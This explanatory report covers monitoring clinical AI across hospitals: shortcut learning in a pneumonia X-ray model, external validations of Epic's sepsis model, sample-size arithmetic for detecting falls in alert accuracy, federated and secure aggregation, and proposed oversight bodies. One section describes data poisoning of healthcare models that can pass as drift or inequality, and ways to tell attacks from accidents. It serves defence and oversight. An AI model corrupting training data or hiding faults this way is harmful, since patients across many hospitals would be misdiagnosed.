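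Comparison can also expose a model that works only where its developers built it. A hospital that has only its own figures can't tell whether it bought a poor model or has unusual patients. And if somebody deliberately corrupted a model, each hospital might mistake the effects for ordinary errors. Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026), in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, warn that a single institution may see only part of a wider failure. Their preprint is a conceptual argument, but its two cases, a pneumonia model and a sepsis alert, come from studies of real patient data.

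### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from other hospitals. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They kept the Indiana images out of the pneumonia training to use as an outside test.

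The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The higher figure was partly due to the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could score well by identifying where an image came from. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in almost three-quarters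 of these pairs the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient revealed the site, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency patients from ward patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

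When the researchers tested the joint model on each training hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and the pooled test had made it look better than it was at either training hospital. With the threshold set in each test to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test, 55% at Mount Sinai, and 77% at both the NIH and Indiana. A body that pools data from many hospitals could overestimate a model's performance in the same way.

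To test the explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
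| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on, but in Indiana all four unbalanced models did worse than the balanced one. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the training sets were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

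Results were less dramatic for models trained at one hospital. The Mount Sinai model's score fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH, and the NIH model's fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a real decline. No hospital was using these research models for care.

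### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers tested it. Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

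Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these. It generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, only 843 of which involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Clinicians had also recognised many of the same patients, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Its AUC was 0.63.

Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes much of the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's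 analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

A single hospital discovered this problem from its own records, and any other customer with enough statisticians could have done the same. But Michigan could not tell from its own data whether the model was weak everywhere or just a poor fit for a large academic hospital. Finding out took further studies.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse in hospitals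 with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. Finding this pattern required data from several hospitals, because a single hospital has only one mix of patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which customers can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

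| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. In the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. But large differences between sites remained even though all four health systems had tuned the new version locally. If a hospital with patients more like Michigan's copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many cases that a threshold of 14 would catch.

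The bottom row also matters when interpreting the AUC. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients had no usable prediction before they developed sepsis, and the AUC excludes them.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Pooling "Epic sepsis alerts" without recording the version would mix two quite different models.

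### A change that reached 24 hospitals

Some changes affect several hospitals at once. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

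Michigan's nurses noticed the problem without help from other hospitals, and Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after they complained about the number. The comparison showed that hospitals in four health systems were having a similar experience, which made a fault in Michigan's own settings a less likely explanation. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the comparison did not establish that the model had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the patients who remained were sicker.

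### How many alerts it takes to notice a fault

Nurses notice when their alerts double, but they are much less likely to notice a failure shared across hospitals that lowers a tool's PPV by a few percentage points. Suppose a small hospital gets ten sepsis alerts a week and knows from long experience that 20% of them are right. A vendor's update then lowers the PPV to 15%.

The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. In statistical terms, this is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, for which the normal distribution gives the values 1.645 and 0.842. The standard deviation for a single alert is √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.400 before the fall and √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.357 after it. The number of alerts needed is

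n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.357) / (0.20 − 0.15)]² ≈ 368

A hospital that gets ten alerts a week needs 37 weeks to collect enough of them to detect a fault introduced by an update. If the update causes the same fault at 20 such hospitals, they can pool their results, collect 200 alerts a week and detect it in under two weeks.

Pooling is nearly useless when PPV falls at only one hospital. If 19 hospitals stay at 20% and one falls to 15%, the pooled PPV is (19 × 20% + 15%) / 20 = 19.75%. The pooled figure therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point instead of five, and by the same formula, detecting that takes about 158,000 alerts. A centre that looked only at the pooled figure would need 15 years to find a fault that the hospital could have found alone in 37 weeks.

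| Where the PPV falls from 20% to 15% | What the centre examines | Alerts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 hospitals | All 20 pooled | 368 | Under 2 weeks |
| Five hospitals with the same software version | All 20 pooled | About 6,200 | 31 weeks |
| Five hospitals with the same software version | Those five pooled | 368 | Just over 7 weeks |
| One hospital | All 20 pooled | About 158,000 | 15 years |
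| One hospital | Each hospital separately, with a stricter test | About 810 at that hospital | 81 weeks |

The last row uses a stricter test because the ordinary 5% test would wrongly flag about one in 20 hospitals without a fault in each round. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.25% for each hospital solves that problem but more than doubles the wait. Bigger faults can be detected sooner. If the PPV at one hospital fell to 5%, the stricter test would need only about 76 alerts, or eight weeks.

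A centre therefore can't replace a hospital's own control charts, which remain the quickest way to find many local faults. It is better at finding faults that several hospitals share but, judging by the table, it needs to know what those hospitals have in common. Recording each hospital's software version cuts the time to detect the five-hospital fault from 31 weeks to about seven. A centre could also group hospitals by scanner, laboratory system or alert threshold, although each extra grouping raises the chance of a false alarm.

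The calculation is optimistic. It counts only alerts with a confirmed outcome, and confirmation can take weeks. It treats each alert as independent, although one patient may set off several. It also assumes the hospital knows its old PPV exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the old PPV from past alerts, it needs about 710 alerts from before the update and another 710 from after it.

The least realistic assumption is that all the hospitals start at 20%. Suppose instead that ten have a PPV of 25% and ten have 15%, so the pooled PPV is still 20%. If the first ten send only half their usual number of alerts one month, the pooled PPV drops to 18.3% even though no tool has changed. The centre should therefore compare each hospital's PPV with its own past PPV before combining the changes across hospitals.

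### Differences that are not faults

Direct comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. Suppose that at two hospitals, a sepsis alert is right for 25% of the emergency patients it flags and 10% of the ward patients. Emergency patients account for 80% of alerts at the first hospital and 20% at the second. The overall PPV is 22% at the first and 13% at the second, even though the alert works equally well for each group of patients at both hospitals.

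Separating the two groups removes the difference in this example, but real patients vary in many more ways. Even within one hospital, the signs of sepsis vary between services. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 analysis, found that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent link across all nine services.

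Statisticians can partly correct for such differences through risk adjustment, which estimates the result expected at each hospital given its patients. *An administrative model for benchmarking hospitals on their 30-day sepsis mortality* (Darby, Davis and colleagues, 2019) presents such an adjustment for comparing hospitals' sepsis deaths. A centre would need a similar adjustment for each type of tool, and no adjustment can account for unrecorded differences.

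A model's measured performance can differ with the definition of sepsis used, even when the patients are identical. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently across 198,494 encounters in one health system and scored it against three standard definitions.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
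|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

If three hospitals had each chosen a different definition of sepsis, a centre might have ranked them and sent investigators to the lowest-ranked one. Which definition comes out best also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC, but at the reported thresholds its PPV was only 6.8%, compared with 11.4% for Sepsis-3.

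The same difficulty affects images. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a radiologist's every mention of possible pneumonia as a case, which probably explains part of that hospital's high rate. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, a 2023 study, found the opposite effect in children's X-rays, with several methods scoring lower on images from a hospital with stricter diagnostic criteria than on a public dataset.

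Hospitals also have to measure a model's performance in the same way for their results to be comparable. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untuned copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals. Using the highest relevant score for each hospitalisation gave an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Judging predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%. The first method shows whether the model ever flagged the right patients, and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

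Treatment can distort a comparison between hospitals in either direction. Successful treatment makes correct alerts look wrong, so a tool may seem worse at the hospital that responds faster. But Wong and colleagues, in their 2026 study, applied Sepsis-3 in a way that requires a culture and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction. Under that definition, an alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the tool look better.

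The model's inputs may also reflect what doctors already suspect. HealthITAnalytics reported that in a later Michigan study, the Epic model's accuracy was only about 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A hospital whose doctors order cultures early could therefore report better accuracy than one whose doctors wait, even if both use the same software and treat similar patients.

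### Attacks that look like ordinary errors

The failures described so far were accidental, but data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. Unlike tampering with a single scan or record, it can make the model keep repeating the error for later patients, in output that looks normal.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) reviews 41 security studies and applies their findings to eight hypothetical attacks on health care. It concludes that hospitals would struggle to detect such attacks. Errors concentrated in one group of patients could pass for a known health inequality, and a gradual decline in performance could pass for drift. Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model jointly without sharing their records, makes the corruption harder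 to trace to its source. An attack on a vendor could affect dozens or hundreds of institutions at once.

Abtahi estimates that attacks usually go undetected for 6 to 12 months, and for several years in some settings. These estimates come from reasoning about how hospitals monitor their tools, not from timing the discovery of real attacks. The longest, three to five years, is for a system that allocates donor organs, where there are few patients and outcomes take a long time to emerge.

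A footnote describes the eight scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents. Abtahi rates his confidence as medium for five of them and low for three. An earlier preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), used firmer wording. It described the 6-to-12-month range as "observed across different attack types", so anyone who quotes the preprint may mistake an estimate for a measurement.

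The underlying security studies are evidence that poisoning is technically possible, because researchers corrupted models in experiments, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts it against a hospital. Hospitals have good reason to guard their training data, but no measured attack rate on which to base a detection budget.

### Telling an attack from drift

Comparing hospitals would help to locate a problem, but it would be much less useful for determining whether someone caused it deliberately, because an attack and an accident can produce the same figures.

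| What the comparison finds | Innocent explanation | Deliberate explanation | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's results get worse | A new laboratory code or different patients | Somebody altered that hospital's data | Local change records and access logs |
| Results get worse wherever a new version runs | A faulty update | Somebody interfered with the vendor's model | The vendor's training and release records |
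| One group of patients does badly at every site | Too few such patients in the training data | Somebody corrupted the training data | The origin of the data, and tests of a separately trained model |

Drift often has a cause that staff can check. If performance began to decline on the day the laboratory changed its codes, and reversing the change restores it, an attack is unlikely. If no known change explains the decline, the centre has a reason to ask for a security investigation, but the evidence of an attack is still weak because hospitals fail to record many ordinary changes.

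Abtahi proposes comparing different models as well as different hospitals. If one vendor's model disagrees with several others about the same type of patient, specialists would investigate. This resembles the five-model check that Fang and colleagues tested on head CTs, and both can miss errors that the models share. Abtahi's comparison also can't distinguish a poisoned model from one that is simply poor. Abtahi describes these arrangements as unvalidated and has not assessed their cost or whether hospitals could run them.

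He also argues that privacy law in the United States and Europe can make attacks harder to find by limiting how institutions combine patient records. Those limits do make it harder to trace an unusual pattern through individual cases, but much of the comparison described here needs only totals. In the 2026 sepsis validation, Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and combined the results, so no patient data passed between sites. Totals are less useful when the affected group is small, because the centre has little statistical power and a count of one or two might identify a patient.

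A hospital can restrict or pause the tool to protect patients, and preserve the evidence, before it knows whether the fault was deliberate. The possibility of an attack matters more when the hospital chooses a repair. Rolling back to last month's version would normally fix a faulty update, but if somebody corrupted the training data a year ago, last month's version may have the same fault.

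## How a centre serving many hospitals could be organised

A centre serving many hospitals would collect signals about their clinical AI, analyse them, and warn or advise the hospitals. Comparing hospitals can reveal shared failures that are not visible in one hospital's figures, but someone has to decide what each hospital sends, who examines it and who can act on the result. Central oversight exists only in part, as pilots, a registry for one specialty, and plans that have not been carried out.

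### What hospitals send

Suppose 40 invented hospitals use the same sepsis alert. They could send a centre four kinds of data.

| Data | Example | What the centre could find | Main gap | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 200 alerts this week, 40 of them correct | A fall in PPV or a broken data feed | Which patients the tool failed | Low, unless the counts are small |
| Summary statistics | PPV by ward and age group | A fault that affects one group of patients | Why it affects them | Higher, because the groups are smaller |
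| Incident reports | "No alert, patient went to intensive care" | Rare or unexpected faults | How common they are | Moderate, because free text can identify people |
| Raw records | Each patient's tests, scores, treatment and outcome | Patterns that nobody thought to count | Anything staff did not record | High |

Hospitals have to use the same descriptions for whatever they send to the centre. Lipskiy and Flowerday warn that a centre cannot tell local noise from a shared problem without common definitions, model versions, alert thresholds and reporting rules.

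The centre also needs a register of which hospitals use each version, including hospitals that report nothing. Suppose 60 hospitals use the scribe that began to leave out allergies after an update, and the vendor has updated 20 of them. Four hospitals report a missing allergy, and all four have the new version. If the version made no difference, the chance that all four reports would come from updated hospitals would be (20/60) × (19/59) × (18/58) × (17/57), or about 1%. The centre couldn't calculate this without the register. The calculation assumes that all 60 hospitals are equally likely to report a problem. Hospitals that install updates early may also be better at reporting, so the centre should ask several of the 40 hospitals still on the old version to search their notes for missing allergies.

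A centre that counted only the software's errors could easily exaggerate the harm they caused. In Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model, the software missed 1,709 hospitalisations with sepsis, but Lipskiy and Flowerday point out that in 1,030 of them the patient still received timely antibiotics. To estimate harm, the centre would need to know how many patients each version of the software affected, for how long, and how many bad outcomes the fault caused. The last of these is often the hardest to establish, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patients without the fault.

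### Keeping patient records in the hospital

In central collection, hospitals copy patient records into one database. In federated analysis, the records stay in each hospital and only results leave it. For the sepsis alert, a federated check might run as follows:

1. The centre writes a program that counts alerts, correct alerts and missed cases, using one definition of sepsis.
2. Each hospital runs the program on its own records.
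3. Hospital staff check that the totals do not identify anyone, then send them to the centre.
4. The centre compares each hospital's totals with its earlier ones, and combines the changes across hospitals that use the same version.

A central database is more convenient for the analysts. They can ask a new question and have the answer that afternoon, read the record behind an odd result, or follow a patient who moves between hospitals. In the federated arrangement, 40 hospitals have to run a new program for each new question, and the slowest may take weeks. Mistakes are also harder to spot. If one hospital stores lactate in a different unit, the program may return the wrong count without showing an error. But a single break-in at a central database could expose patients from every hospital, and each hospital would need a legal basis for handing over its records.

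Lipskiy and Flowerday favour federated analysis where possible. Hospitals would keep patient-level data and share standard performance measures, incident reports and model version details. To make the results comparable, they suggest using the existing standards HL7 FHIR (a format for exchanging health records) and the OMOP Common Data Model (a common layout for health databases).

Small counts remain a privacy problem even in federated analysis. Hospitals could withhold any count below five, but if 20 hospitals each had three missed cases of sepsis among pregnant patients, the centre would see none of the 60 cases.

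Cryptography can avoid this problem. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 3, 2 and 4 missed cases. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 17 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it from its own.

- A sends 3 + 17 + 8 = 28.
- B sends 2 − 17 + 5 = −10.
- C sends 4 − 8 − 5 = −9.

The random numbers cancel when the centre adds the three messages, leaving the true total of 9. A real system would use much larger numbers. The centre never learns how many cases any one hospital had, which protects patients but also hides a hospital where the tool is getting worse. The technique is therefore suited to finding shared failures among small groups of patients, but it can't replace each hospital's own monitoring.

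Federated analysis seems the better choice for routine monitoring, since most of the comparisons need only totals. When the centre finds a serious fault, the affected hospitals could give it a few records, without names, to examine.

### From a signal to a warning

To judge whether an unusual figure means anything, the centre needs at least a statistician, a clinician who knows how wards use the tool, and an engineer who can read release notes and logs.

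The centre could not pass on every alarm. Suppose all 40 hospitals use the same 40 tools, and the centre checks five measures for each tool at each hospital every week, making 8,000 checks. With the three-standard-deviation limits described earlier, about 22 would raise a false alarm each week.

The centre could act only when several hospitals cross the limit for the same measure and tool in the same week. Chance alone would produce about one such coincidence a week if the rule required two hospitals, and about two a year if it required three. These estimates assume that hospitals' figures vary independently, which they wouldn't in a bad flu season, when the patients change everywhere at once. Requiring three hospitals would also miss a fault that affects only one or two, so a person should review any report of serious harm straight away, whatever the figures are.

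Before issuing a warning, the centre would ask the affected hospitals to rule out local causes and ask the vendor what it had changed. The warning should name the affected version, give the number of hospitals with confirmed cases and, like a hospital's own message to its staff, include practical instructions. Each hospital would reply with the version it uses, what it found and what it did, so the centre could tell whether the warning had reached the people who needed it.

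The centre also needs to give hospitals something in return during months with few problems, or they may stop sending data. A useful regular report would compare each hospital's results with its own past results and with those of similar hospitals using the same version of the AI system.

### A framework borrowed from public health

Lipskiy and Flowerday base their design on the way health authorities watch for outbreaks. The centre, which they call a sentinel observatory, would draw on three sources:

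- **Routine indicators** are regular figures on performance, results for different groups of patients, and outcomes.
- **Event reports** include clinicians' complaints, patient safety reports, vendors' notices and published tests of a tool.
- **Sentinel sites** are hospitals chosen to report in more detail than others, with reviews of individual cases.

Monthly figures, doctors' complaints and sentinel sites can make up for one another's gaps. A monthly figure might never reveal that an AI scribe occasionally records a father's illness as his son's, but a doctor's complaint could. Routine figures can show a slow fall in positive predictive value, which complaints would be a poor way to detect. Staff at a sentinel site could then examine cases closely enough to find the cause.

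The framework would set thresholds in advance for auditing a tool, pausing it or returning to an older version. It would also define what counts as an AI incident. The minimum evidence would be a decline in performance, the patients affected, the setting, and a link to an outcome. Requiring a link to an outcome would suit an investigation better than a first report. The pharmacist who withheld the amoxicillin prevented the bad outcome, so a centre with that requirement for first reports would have ignored hers.

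For faults that spread across many hospitals, Lipskiy and Flowerday propose a joint response inspired by the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which the World Health Organization coordinates help during outbreaks. Hospitals would investigate together, approach the vendor together and share what they learned about repairs. Starting a joint response would depend on whether the event was serious, unusual, spread across jurisdictions and likely to benefit from coordination.

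The proposal acknowledges that the comparison with disease has limits. Software faults reach hospitals through purchases, updates and copied settings, not from patient to patient, so the remedy is a rollback or a changed threshold rather than quarantine. The proposed scheme would cover only widely used tools with serious consequences, leaving out research models and low-risk software.

Lipskiy and Flowerday want sentinel sites to be hospitals with strong analytical skills, but they also want a variety of patients, working conditions and resources. These aims conflict because the hospitals best able to review cases tend to be large academic centres, while a fault may do most damage in a small hospital with nobody to spot it. A centre could lend analysts to a few small hospitals, though that would cost more than recruiting volunteers from universities.

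They argue that such an observatory could have revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model sooner than any single institution. That is plausible, but Epic's figures differed from Michigan's largely because the two used different definitions of sepsis. If the observatory had accepted Epic's definition, it might have collected reassuring results from hundreds of hospitals.

Nobody has tested the framework in operation. Lipskiy and Flowerday give no numerical thresholds and leave cost, feasibility and legal basis to later research. They suggest starting with a pilot involving five to ten varied health systems and a small number of high-impact tools. The pilot should record how long each hospital took to notice a fault on its own, to check whether the centre was any faster.

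### Annual reviews and a national register

A British proposal relies on inspections instead of a continuous flow of data. Regional ethics committees would review AI products after installation and share their findings through a central registry. In Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *From Ethics to Assurance*, John Uttley, innovation director at an organisation that supports the National Health Service (NHS), compares the idea to the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars.

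Each review would cover accuracy, bias, explanations of the tool's output, data security, and feedback from users. Expert panels would assess a product once for the whole country, and each NHS trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals) would check only its own installation. A public dashboard would show whether a product was up to date, due for review or suspended. NHS England and the medical regulator would look for national trends and issue safety bulletins.

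This would spare hospitals much repeated work, and Uttley says that most trusts lack the skills to verify a vendor's evidence themselves. But if a faulty update arrived the day after an annual review, patients could be exposed to it for most of a year unless something triggered an earlier check. Uttley would require one after retraining, a significant change in data or a reported incident. This helps only if somebody declares the change or notices the incident.

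The review schedule also puts summarisation tools in the low-risk group, with a check every two to three years or at a major release, although a summary that omits an allergy can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. The inspections would work better alongside continuous monitoring than in place of it.

### FAMOS in Leeds and Glasgow

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), developed by the British company Newton's Tree, shows how data could flow between hospitals, vendors and a national body. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) studied it in the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the regulator works with developers to test how its rules apply to new products. Four of the 40 applicants completed the scheme's pilot, which ended in March 2025.

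MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three measures on the FAMOS dashboard: the quality of the data entering a tool, changes in its output, and how often staff agree with it. A hospital can see every product monitored at its site and examine the data behind a trend. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own product at all sites. The design also lets bodies such as MHRA and NHS England see combined trends across products and sites, without data on individuals.

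The retrospective study ran at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at Greater Glasgow and Clyde, using chest X-ray tools from Qure.ai and Annalise. The planned sample was nearly 3,000 patients. The pilot covered 180 reports, according to the MHRA's summary, which was published before the final analysis was finished.

The interim results suggest that the technical side works. Data reached the dashboard quickly, and Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that it took less than 20 seconds after the tool produced its output. Glasgow's X-rays had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. The Glasgow X-rays also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A centre that treated Glasgow as one site could mistake a change in the share of X-rays from each hospital for drift.

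The findings about staff are less certain. In Glasgow, readers agreed with the AI more often as time went on, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly steady. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. But the four Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working normal hours. With only four readers at each site, the study can't separate the effects of experience and fatigue, and MHRA notes that one person could have caused the trend.

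Rising agreement with the tool is also ambiguous, like light editing of a scribe's drafts, because the tool may have been right. FAMOS can flag the change, but explaining it requires independent diagnoses. The MHRA case study says the pattern "may suggest" a susceptibility to automation bias, while the Newton's Tree article, written by the company's chief executive, presents that susceptibility as a finding.

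The MHRA also found no settled method for choosing the thresholds at which a hospital or regulator should act. Without them, officials could track many measures on a national dashboard but would have no agreed basis for deciding when to contact anyone.

*Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a company description on a UK government website, calls the service vendor-neutral and says Newton's Tree does not resell the AI tools. But FAMOS is part of a commercial platform through which hospitals assess and download these tools, so the company benefits when hospitals use more of them. If the Leeds pilot succeeds, the company plans to extend the service there to CT and MRI tools.

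### National infrastructure and the problem of thresholds

NHS England is exploring another route for performance data, the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by NHS organisations. The second phase of the AI Airlock, from April 2025 to March 2026, considered how the platform could support monitoring of NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which produces discharge summaries. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) presents this as a case study, not as evidence that a national monitoring service is running.

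The case study's most useful idea is to link monitoring to updates. The same measures, including the hallucination rate and the completeness of summaries, would track the tool in use and determine whether a planned change, such as a new language model or a rewritten instruction, could go ahead. A centre could run these checks once for a shared tool, so that hospitals would not each have to run their own. Clinicians would still need to calibrate the automatic scores, and the study found that a language model was not sufficient as the only judge.

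Two other products in the same phase illustrate the threshold problem. Eye2Gene, which helps to detect genetic eye disease, has so few patients that reliable triggers are hard to define. Pooling would help, although even a national total might be small. With DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, the concern was that an acceptable overall result may hide poor performance in a particular group. In large pooled datasets, a tiny and harmless change can also be statistically significant, so MHRA advises that thresholds should reflect clinical importance as well as statistics.

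### A radiology registry and help for small hospitals

The American College of Radiology, a professional society, runs a registry called Assess-AI for imaging tools. Departments contribute the tools' results and information from radiologists' reports, so the registry can compare a tool's findings with the radiologists' and one department with another. The reports give the registry something close to a diagnosis for each scan, whereas FAMOS relies on trends and agreement. But radiologists' reports can be wrong, and if the software and the radiologist miss the same small bleed, the registry would count that as agreement. It also cannot monitor the sepsis alerts and scribes that many hospitals use outside radiology.

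Small hospitals need practical help as much as comparative data. The Health AI Partnership, an American collaboration with roots at Duke, offers guidance and support to organisations adopting AI. Such a service can help a hospital write its policies and choose its tests, but it cannot replace a monitoring centre, because giving advice does not let the adviser continuously track how each tool performs.

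A shared service could combine the two. For example, ten small hospitals that use the same version of a scribe could share the 300-note check described earlier, reading 30 notes each. Together they could rule out error rates above about 1%, while a hospital relying on its own 30 notes could rule out only rates above about 10%. The pooled result would still be a poor guide to errors at a hospital with unusual patients or poor microphones, so each hospital would need somebody on site to look for local problems.

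### Four possible owners

A vendor, a hospital network, a professional society or the state could own the centre. Ownership affects what the centre can see and do.

| Owner | Likely funding | Access to vendor data | Power to stop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Licence fees | Full for its own product, none for competitors' | Can often switch its product off everywhere |
| Hospital network | Its hospitals' budgets | Whatever its contracts secure | Can order its own hospitals to stop |
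| Professional society | Membership and registry fees, grants | Voluntary, unless members demand it | Can only advise |
| State | Taxes or a levy on vendors | Can require it by law | Can restrict or ban a product if the law allows |

**The vendor could run the centre.** It knows which version each customer runs and can see technical errors at all of them. In Great Britain, manufacturers of medical devices already have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale. But the vendor would be judging its own work. If it announced a fault, it could lose customers and give injured patients evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers might prefer to have the fault repaired quietly. The vendor also may not know which patients turned out to be ill unless hospitals share patient outcomes.

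A **hospital network** could run the centre. It has no product to defend, bears much of the cost when a tool harms its patients, and can change practice in its own hospitals quickly. A large network can also bargain for logs and notice of updates. But its executives may have chosen the tool and may be reluctant to tell outsiders that it failed. The network also sees only its own hospitals, so independent ones, which probably need the most help, would be left out. Even a large network may not monitor AI closely. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found no mention of AI in a reporting system that serves the department's whole network.

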